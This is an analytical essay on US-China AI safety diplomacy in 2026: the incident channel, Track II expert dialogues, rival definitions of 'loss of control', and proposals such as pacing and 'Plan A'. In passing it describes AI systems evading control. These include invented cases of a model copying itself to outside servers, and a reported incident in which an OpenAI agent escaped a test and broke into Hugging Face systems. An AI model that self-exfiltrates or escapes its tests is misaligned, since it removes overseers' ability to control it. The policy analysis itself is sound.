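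Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that SI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the White House had used in 2024, because an officer who spends a minute approving a machine's list of 500 targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

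If Bessent used "SI" to mean AI in general, the agreement would affect weapons that both armies already have, but if he meant superhuman AI, it would affect nothing in service today. The context suggests he meant AI in general, since he was using the administration's usual term.

Bessent gave an American account of what the two leaders said in private. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes no Chinese official on the agreement, and Xi's call for human control is too general to confirm either version of it. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries have also promised a memorandum on crisis communication, which might be a natural place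 to write down the agreement's terms.

### Who would answer the phone?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks. Bessent wants each government to use it to alert the other quickly when something goes badly wrong with one of its own country's models. By November 17, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

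Different expectations of AGI could do the most damage in the choice of threshold. Suppose a laboratory finds during testing that a model has copied its own files to an outside server, and staff delete the copy within an hour. An official who thinks people may lose control of AI within a few years would see an early warning that the other government should hear about. One who thinks of AI as an industrial tool would consider it a fixed bug and see no reason to tell a rival.

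The two officials would more easily agree about an incident that had already caused harm, such as a model shutting down hospital computers in both countries. A threshold based on damage would therefore be easier to negotiate than one based on a model's behaviour, but it would give warning later. To use behaviour as the threshold, the negotiators would first have to agree on which kinds are dangerous, and why.

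### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange for November 2026, but on November 17 it was still upcoming. Six days later the Brookings Institution scheduled an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the incident channel. The announcement doesn't mention a completed round.

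As of December 5, there appears to be no public report that the two governments' specialists held a separate meeting of the dialogue in November, though they may have met quietly. Either government could also count Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen that month, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. But the presidents discussed AI alongside tariffs, Iran and soybeans, which isn't the exchange on testing methods that Bessent had described. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

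### What slowed the talks?

The AI talks have been slow, but so have other talks between the two governments. At their May 2026 summit, Trump and Xi created a Board of Trade to reduce tariffs on goods that neither side considers sensitive. It first met six months later, on November 13. The AI dialogue, agreed at the same summit, had its first exchange after four months. The board's work doesn't require agreement about AGI, so at least some of the delay in the AI talks is probably the usual pace of US-China diplomacy.

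Export controls are the best-documented obstacle specific to AI. Chinese officials complained about them in Geneva, and Lucero reports that China resisted American attempts to discuss risk separately. The controls limited what the two sides could agree on but did not stop them from meeting. Xi received Trump three days after the latest restrictions and still discussed guardrails. He may have judged that keeping the trade truce, which expires in January, mattered more than protesting.

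Putting AI into the trade negotiations gave it the attention of Bessent and He Lifeng, two very senior officials who meet regularly. But the AI talks now also depend on relations over tariffs and rare earths, so a dispute about soybeans could postpone a discussion of model testing. Neither official is a specialist in AI, and the work needs specialists.

Responsibility is divided within both governments. China's Commerce Ministry says that follow-up belongs to the trade mechanism, but *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026) shows that the Foreign Ministry has its own coordinator for AI. In Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson still used the 2024 name for the talks. On the American side, Bessent leads the dialogue while Kratsios limits its scope. Bessent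 had also voiced disagreement with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played this down after Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne. These divisions could easily explain why the channel has no known staff or thresholds.

The evidence that Taiwan directly slowed the talks is weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* lists Taiwan, advanced chips and AI among the hardest questions, which the Board of Trade seems designed to avoid. Neither government mentioned Taiwan in its summary of the Geneva talks or in the September passages on AI. A crisis over Taiwan would probably end the talks, but that doesn't explain why they were slow in a fairly calm year.

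Mistrust is harder to assess because it can look just like a disagreement about timelines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one official sees a 50% chance of a catastrophic AI system within five years but only a 10% chance that the other government would keep its promises. If the two are independent, this official should see a 5% chance that the danger arises and the agreement holds. A second official with the two percentages reversed would also arrive at 5%. Both would put little effort into an agreement, so an observer at the talks couldn't tell which of them was sceptical about AGI.

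Expectations of AGI may have had more influence before the talks than during them. Fear that China would reach AGI first was one reason for the US chip controls, which then became China's main complaint in Geneva. The American expectation that AGI would arrive soon may therefore have slowed the talks without anyone there arguing about dates. If Chinese officials came to expect AGI soon too, they might worry more about the risks, but they would also have a stronger reason to demand the chips.

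## What have unofficial expert dialogues done about the gap?

American and Chinese experts kept meeting during the more than two years between their governments' first and second talks on AI. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied these meetings in 2026, cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial, or "Track II", dialogues on AI safety between China and the West.

The longest-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The two teams first met in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Each team now understands much better what the other means, but there is little sign that their forecasts have converged. In January 2025, after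 11 rounds, Ryan Hass of Brookings said that the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical about when AGI would arrive, or whether it would at all.

### What experts can do that officials can't

Governments often break off talks to show anger. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several military, police and climate dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When an American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart about a spy balloon in 2023, the Chinese military didn't connect the call. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued through both episodes, although Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, says that new sanctions made it harder to talk.

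Experts can also try out an idea without committing anyone to it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation recorded at a UN conference, the American participant R. David Edelman says governments have "total deniability" and can adopt what they like or walk away. Edelman, who has worked in government, adds that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. Edelman thinks the dialogue has lasted because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Hass describes its progress as jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others suddenly achieving a lot.

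In Brookings' public discussion *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several participants explained how the rounds work. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, had worried that each country would build up military AI based on wrong guesses about the other. The teams published nothing for the first few years and got to know one another through dinners and side conversations. They also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thinks these memos were among their most useful work, because a country that believes its rival is unaware of the dangers has a reason to neglect safety too.

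Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the group, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused it. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most.

The thirteenth round, in Dubai on November 15 and 16, 2025, brought together more than 30 people. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025), they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and used specific cases to compare ways of managing them. They ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, and compared what each side meant by "loss of control".

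### One term, two definitions

The Chinese and American teams noticed early on that they used the same words differently. They took encouragement from the five established nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion. By early 2023 the Chinese team had proposed 64 AI terms and the American team 42, and they had worked out a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The published result is a pair of parallel glossaries, in which each team gives its own definitions.

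The two teams' definitions of "loss of control", both published on January 20, 2026, show what this work can achieve. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team updates, the term means that people can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers systems that people can't effectively oversee. It adds systems that fail to pursue the goals people intended, and lists the spread of weapons knowledge to terrorists as another type of loss of control. The table applies both definitions to three invented cases.

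| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside servers and nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| A company's AI agent pursues the wrong goal, but staff notice and switch it off | Not loss of control | Loss of control |
| A terrorist gets instructions for a chemical weapon from a model that obeys its user | Not loss of control (Americans would usually call it misuse) | Loss of control |

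Without the glossaries, an American who heard a Chinese expert say that loss of control was already happening would think of the first case, and might be alarmed or baffled. Once both have read the definitions, they can see that the Chinese expert may mean the second or third. That clears up the verbal disagreement, but they may still disagree on questions that definitions can't settle: how soon a model could do what the one in the first case does, whether existing safeguards would stop it, and which of the three cases one government should report to the other.

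Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry with the wider Chinese definition, also addresses the extreme case. He quotes a Chinese AI safety framework that describes a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The framework gives no date for this.

Li also borrows two tests of control from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and organises or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company that sets an AI agent's goals and supervises its work might have overall control without effective control of each step. Two experts could accept both definitions and still disagree about which kind of control people need to keep over AI.

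### What the experts said about AGI

The American glossary has no entry for AGI, but the participants discussed the term in the January 2025 conversation. When Hass asked the Chinese side why the two teams expected different things of AGI, Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, gave a philosophical explanation. Dong said that in the Chinese tradition, people acquire intelligence through experience and keep approaching the truth without fully reaching it, so a claim to have completed general intelligence invites caution. Western philosophy also recognises knowledge that goes beyond experience, which may make AGI seem more achievable.

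This explanation is interesting but limited. The belief that knowledge comes from experience has a long history in the West too, and in the conference surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machines sooner than others did. The Chinese speakers also disagreed with one another. Lu Chuanying, the international relations scholar who has called AGI timelines too optimistic, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Dong said many Chinese professors and experts thought a breakthrough was possible within about five years, and Xiao described a "very fierce debate" inside China. Dong's practical reasons fit the evidence better: doubts about relying on language models, and investors who want quick returns.

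Schneider suggested a way around the question. She said that AGI comes in degrees, and that the risk of war depends less on whether a system really is AGI than on whether leaders think it is and let it make decisions for them. A general who wrongly believes that a machine has excellent judgment could start a war in 2027 even if AGI never arrives.

### Signing a statement without agreeing on a date

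The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), another Track II series, bring leading scientists together to write joint public statements. Four people convened the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists who signed the first three statements.

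At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their makers, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Signing did not require anyone to change a forecast. The signatories included Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang, who disagreed in public that same month about how far scaling would go. Huang Tiejun, a critic of language models, also signed, as did Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who later declined to say when superintelligence would arrive.

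The third statement, which the group agreed on in Venice that September, did mention timing, but loosely. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that the scientists expected AI to match and surpass human intelligence "in the coming decades", and noted that many experts thought it would happen imminently. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2050 could both accept that wording. Tang Jie of Zhipu and Sam Bowman of Anthropic both signed the statement.

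In Shanghai in July 2025, the group relied less on forecasts and more on evidence about existing systems. It said some of these systems had already shown that they could and would undermine their makers' attempts to control them. The group asked for mandatory safety evaluations and global red lines that other countries could verify.

The London statement of April 2026 contains a firm date, though for cyberattack abilities rather than AGI. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that on current trends, non-state actors with few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It says that the United States and China in particular have a responsibility to coordinate, and calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. A date was probably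 easier to accept for cyberattack abilities because researchers can test whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, whereas they don't agree on what would count as AGI.

These statements are good evidence that eminent scientists in both countries take catastrophic risks seriously. They are weaker evidence of how far the agreement extends, because organisers choose whom to invite and can soften the wording until everyone will sign. Signing may also fail to restrain the signatories. Two and a half years after Zhang Peng endorsed a red line against AI that improves itself autonomously, Zhipu set aside about $3 billion for recursive self-improvement. The company may think it has not crossed the line, because people still supervise the work, but few readers in 2024 would have guessed that the red line allowed it.

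### Diplomats and safety experts

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Kimmel published a small poll in ChinaTalk. The respondents were seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Both groups rated twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on both feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks).

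Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics was valuable, but they differed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that companies in both countries depend on. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

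When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Software repair, one of the two topics the officials rated most feasible, was not among them.

The poll is too small to support precise conclusions. Suppose a score of 3 means even odds and seven officials give a topic an average of 3.14. If one of them changes a 4 to a 2, the average falls to 2.86, and the topic drops from likely to unlikely. Kimmel also recruited the participants through personal contacts and referrals. Some of the topics came from a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues on promising subjects for US-China talks, so it isn't surprising that participants thought them valuable.

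Even so, the split by profession is informative. Both groups saw value in cooperation, but those who had negotiated with China expected less to come of it. Some may remember the 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft, which Kimmel describes as short-lived and unenforceable. People who are pessimistic about dialogue are also less likely to volunteer for Track II work, so experience may explain only part of the difference. The seven officials were all American, so the poll can't show whether former Chinese negotiators share their pessimism. It also didn't include a question about when AGI would arrive.

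### Who is missing from the room?

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has few participants who build AI. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most people in Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, and that this could narrow the discussion to geopolitics. Their criticism carries weight because Sun Chenghao belongs to the Tsinghua team. That team's 2024 list has 17 names, and a few other members prefer to stay anonymous. Those named include two retired senior colonels and several scholars of international relations. Only one, Liu Wei, is described as running a technical laboratory, and none represents an AI company.

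A retired colonel may know better than a programmer how a false alarm would reach a commander. But the people best placed to judge how fast models are improving work at the laboratories, and they are mostly absent from these dialogues. IDAIS has much more scientific expertise, and companies have started to join other dialogues. For example, a director from Alibaba's research institute joined a discussion in Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) about what industry can contribute to Track II talks.

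Bringing in more engineers also carries risks. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that participants could reveal how advanced their country's systems are or help a rival build better ones. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control but also more useful, including to an army. They recommend safer subjects, such as how companies test models before release and which red lines nobody should cross.

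Scientists may also have reasons to stay away from these dialogues. In the *Foreign Policy* essay *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to take part without worrying about future travel or their employers' reputations.

Participants choose to attend, so they can give foreigners a distorted picture of opinion in their own country. Lu Chuanying belongs to the Tsinghua team, spoke at the January 2025 event and wrote the chapter on AGI in the centre's 2026 report. An American who follows this dialogue will therefore hear a lot from Lu, a sceptical scholar of international relations, and may hear nothing from Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek. Part of the gap that Hass noticed could come from who took part.

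### Did any of it reach governments?

The best candidate for a case where the dialogue influenced the two governments is Biden and Xi's promise in Lima in November 2024 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team and was an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, said the dialogue's members had already agreed on this aim and were proud when the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary for the promise.

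The order of events is consistent with this, and someone with Kahl's contacts could have passed the idea on. But the United States had already made this promise publicly in 2022, so only China's position changed, and no Chinese official appears to have said publicly that the dialogue was the reason. Forrest also has an interest in believing that the money was well spent.

Misuse by non-state actors is a second possible case. The teams ran an exercise on it in Dubai in November 2025 and, according to a report the Tsinghua centre published in March 2026, discussed it again in Munich in February. IDAIS made it the subject of the London statement in April. The experts were trying to prevent such misuse before Bessent announced the same aim in May, but that spring's advances in AI hacking would have worried officials even without a Track II dialogue.

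Experts' access to officials is easier to show. After the Beijing meeting in 2024, IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, and IDAIS says the officials were enthusiastic. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai in 2025. TMTPost reports that the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton and other conference guests that week. None of this shows that the officials changed a policy.

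Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 shows how hard it is to trace influence. DigiChina identifies it as Xi's first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI. Scientists had been warning Chinese officials about that risk for at least two years, so their arguments may have had some effect. But DigiChina's contributor doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by loss of control as AI safety researchers do, and thinks they may also want to preserve human judgment and power more generally. The Chinese glossary's definition is also broader than the American one. Li based that definition partly on a Chinese policy framework, though, so here the experts were also taking their language from the state.

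## Does cooperation require agreement about AGI?

Two governments can cooperate on AI without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, as long as their commitments require little sacrifice or are useful anyway. The nuclear promise of 2024 and the incident channel of 2026 both meet this condition. Limits on training advanced models are harder to agree on, because a government that doubts the danger will not think they are worth the sacrifice. The disagreement can also damage trust, which matters most when an agreement requires governments to give up a lot.

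### How the gap breeds mistrust

An official who thinks AGI is remote sees little need to limit advanced AI, and so looks for another reason why the Americans want limits. The export controls make containing China an obvious candidate. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see far-reaching proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise, and mentions a Chinese state media op-ed that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a milder version of the complaint in May 2026. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), she wrote that AI security shouldn't become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She added that China would not let the United States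 alone define the frameworks for assessing risk.

An official who expects AGI soon is likely to see the danger as plain, and so may suspect that a counterpart who doubts it is stalling or hiding something. Kimmel describes a vocal camp that thinks drawn-out talks suit China because they delay changes to the status quo. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to the news site Domino Theory. Some Americans go further and wonder whether China has a hidden Manhattan Project.

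None of these people blames different forecasts of AGI for the mistrust, and some of their views don't fit that explanation. Cai wants the two countries to discuss loss of control, so she evidently sees a danger. McGuire's suspicion would make equal sense in a dispute about steel. The two governments also had other reasons to distrust each other in the summer of 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recalls that Washington debated whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models, and that Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Different forecasts of AGI probably aggravate this mistrust more than they cause it.

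Proposals that combine safety with competition make the problem worse. Dario Amodei's September essay, for example, paired a slowdown with limits on chip sales to China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A Chinese reader who doubts that AGI is near would be sure that the chip limits would hurt China but unsure whether the slowdown would bring any benefit.

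### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government is considering an agreement to restrain its most advanced AI work, and it believes AGI will arrive during the agreement with probability p. Restraint avoids harm worth 10p but gives up an advantage worth 4p. It also has a fixed compliance cost, k, for things like inspections and delayed products. The government gains if 10p − 4p − k is above zero, so it accepts if k is below 6p.

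| | Expects AGI soon (p = 0.5) | Doubts it (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 5 | 1 |
| Advantage given up | 2 | 0.4 |
| Accepts if the fixed cost is below | 3 | 0.6 |

The sceptic gives up less, because it doesn't expect AGI to bring much advantage during the agreement, but it accepts only light commitments. If k is 2, the first government signs and the second refuses. But they don't need identical forecasts to agree. At that value of k, any government that puts p above one third will sign, so governments at 40% and 90% could both sign.

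The length of the agreement matters too. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2034 would disagree sharply about p for an agreement that ends in 2029, but much less sharply for one that ends in 2036.

The value of an incident channel for present-day cyberattacks doesn't depend on p. If the channel is worth 1 to each side and costs each 0.2, both gain 0.8. Negotiators could also add a present-day benefit of 1 to the agreement on restraint, which would raise the sceptic's limit from 0.6 to 1.6.

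The example leaves out cheating. Let q be the probability that the other side keeps its word, and suppose that restraint avoids harm only if the other side does so. The gain becomes p × (10q − 4) − k. If q is 0.8, the believer's limit falls from 3 to 2 and the sceptic's from 0.6 to 0.4. If q is below 0.4, neither side should sign even if compliance is no burden, and a government that expects AGI soon has more reason to refuse than one that doubts it. Verification raises q, but it also raises k because governments have to admit inspectors.

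The example also gives both sides the same numbers, which ignores their relative power. A pause could shrink the leading country's advantage and help the one behind. A government may also be sure that AGI is coming but think it fairly safe, in which case the 10 is too high.

### Starting with shared dangers

Several specialists want to start with topics where disagreement about AGI matters least. Singer, at Carnegie, would begin with how to test models for extreme misuse. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix the fault before release. He would not let them share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

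In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each government explain how it finds and reduces certain risks, then do whatever it thinks best, without negotiating. They point to the nuclear promise of 2024, when neither president's restraint depended on the other's and only the timing and context of the announcement needed negotiating. They also would not bargain over China's open-source models, because Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an indirect way to hold back its companies.

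Xiao makes the fullest Chinese case for cooperation despite distrust. She suggests that the two governments could agree on voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities to counter misuse by non-state actors. She also worries that when trust is low, one government could mistake a malfunction in the other's advanced system for a deliberate attack and retaliate. For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical group and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a crisis channel. Among AI's wider effects on society, she thinks child protection and jobs may be the least sensitive subjects. She criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda, which has let the United States shape much of the discussion.

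This approach fits what Chinese security officials say they fear. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes a September 13 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen's first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, and his second was cyberthreats. He didn't mention human extinction. American officials share the worry about cyberattacks, but talks on social stability could quickly turn into an argument about censorship.

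The best objection is that these talks may deal with the wrong problem. If AGI is two years away, officials could spend both years comparing tests and be unprepared when it arrives. Unilateral steps also can't stop a race in which each country would slow down only if the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines and release limits might come later, once regular contact has restored some trust. The worked example partly supports them, because demanding agreements fail in it when q is low. But their reply depends on having time to build trust before AGI arrives, so people who expect AGI later will find it more convincing.

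Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. November's chip rules did not stop the Shenzhen summit, but the regular technical work Xiao has in mind may be easier to disrupt.

### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

If China thinks the drawbacks of a safety commitment outweigh its benefits, the United States could make up the difference by easing its export controls. In the worked example, a sceptical government that faces a fixed cost of 2 needs at least 1.4 in compensation, and better chips might be worth that much to it. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider such a trade. According to Domino Theory, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they didn't stop China from building powerful AI, so the United States shouldn't rule out easing them.

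McGuire would do the opposite and pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls. He thinks a bigger lead would leave the United States free to choose its own AI rules and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic argued in a May policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. The company also gains commercially if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips, but its argument could still be right. Bessent doubts that China would be discussing safety in the same way if it were ahead.

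Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, replies that China may not keep talking about safety with a country that is openly trying to hold it back. He thinks Anthropic's memo doesn't explain how deeper cooperation would survive that.

The two countries' different expectations make trading chips for safety promises both attractive and difficult. A Chinese negotiator who mainly wants chips for factories and online services might think safety promises about AGI a small concession. But an American who expects AGI soon would see those chips as a way for China to build it, so the Americans who most want a safety agreement may be the least willing to give up chips for it. Enforcement would also be uneven, because Washington could not easily take back chips that Chinese companies had already installed if Beijing later broke its promise.

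Singer rejects trading export-control concessions for safety commitments, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the two issues negotiated separately. Separate talks are probably more practical for small commitments, which China has reason to make anyway. They help less with commitments that require large sacrifices, because the side more sceptical about AGI would get nothing in return.

### Self-interest and a slower pace

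More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier". Pacing means slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning research institute in Washington, urged the two governments to discuss the idea that September. It argued that they don't need to trust each other, because each has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

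China's Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing thinks it can manage Chinese laboratories and worries more about an American company releasing a model too early. This is a guess about private beliefs, but it fits the view of some Chinese engineers that loss of control is an American problem for now.

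The proposed talks would start with American officials briefing the Chinese on a recent incident and answering questions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two sides would then try to define a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a Chinese state television post that asked Washington to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. They would also set up a working group on pacing and commit to publishing research on keeping AI under control. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because safer Chinese models would protect Americans too.

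None of this requires the two sides to agree on when AGI will arrive, since models could escape human control before they reach it. But they would still have to agree on how much to slow down. Bessent said on September 8 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Thorbecke reports that Beijing sees the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. If everyone slows down equally, the leading country keeps its lead. The letter also did not define a method of pacing, so nobody yet knows what an inspector would measure.

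The Center for American Progress replies that Bessent is assuming China would refuse, and that American officials could find out by asking. It adds that Washington has already restricted some American models without waiting for China, and that one order kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. That order weakens the claim that the United States can't act first, although delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research, since a company can keep improving the model in private.

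Much also depends on how valuable a lead in AI is. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, told Thompson that each country has a reason to keep going if the other does. But Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists find his view hard to accept. If he is right, a country that slowed down would lose less than Bessent fears.

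### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*. It describes its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other country could inspect. Companies would keep training models there, under a limit on the models' abilities that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when the models were about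 as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The AI Futures Project thinks China could accept this because it shares some American fears and, being behind, would benefit from a deal that kept the two countries level. The direct cost of inspection also looks modest. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances until development could continue safely.

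Plan A's weak point is politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if both countries face the same danger, they still have to settle who keeps the lead. The plan would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Kimmel adds that China seems to be building up to nuclear parity before it will discuss limits, and may treat AI the same way. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision-making procedures, though the two governments would have to agree each time they raised the limit.

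Hidden chips are another worry. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China had the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s, as one estimate suggests, the 1.5% they missed would be about 40,000, or twice what DeepSeek reportedly had in July 2026. The group calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That calculation assumes slow progress in algorithms, since better ones could make 40,000 chips enough much sooner. The plan therefore includes measures to slow such research, and is meant to be completed within a decade or two, before the agreement breaks down.

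Plan A's supporters can fairly reply that nobody else has worked out a large agreement in such detail, and that governments may want one ready if a crisis changes their minds. But the plan requires both governments to take AGI very seriously. In the scenario, powerful new models repeatedly shock Washington into doing so. Unless something similar convinced Beijing, it would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

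### The case against talking

Some Americans think even modest talks do more harm than good. In Kimmel's account, they argue that Beijing can use a dialogue to look responsible while giving up very little. They point to Beijing's poor record on earlier cyber and trade commitments, and fear that the two sides would interpret the same wording differently. When Xi Jinping asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", for example, he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreigners as well as protecting users from AI.

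Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offers a different argument for relying on American strength. "The free world must prevail," from his *Situational Awareness*, argues that a tight race would be the most dangerous situation because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other reaching superintelligence first. On this view, every month of American lead would leave more time for safety.

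A lead improves safety only if the country in front uses it for safety, and American companies also race one another. A lead also doesn't protect either country from accidents. Xiao notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Kimmel accepts many of the hawks' complaints but concludes that the talks should be narrow, with export controls left to the economic negotiators. The hawks can answer that a channel is worthless if nobody answers it, as happened with the military hotline in 2023. That is a better reason to test the new channel regularly than to go without it, since maintaining it takes so little.

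Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, takes a position between the two. In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished, he argued for competing hard but with enough guardrails to prevent conflict, and said no grand bargain would end the rivalry.

### Would convincing Beijing help?

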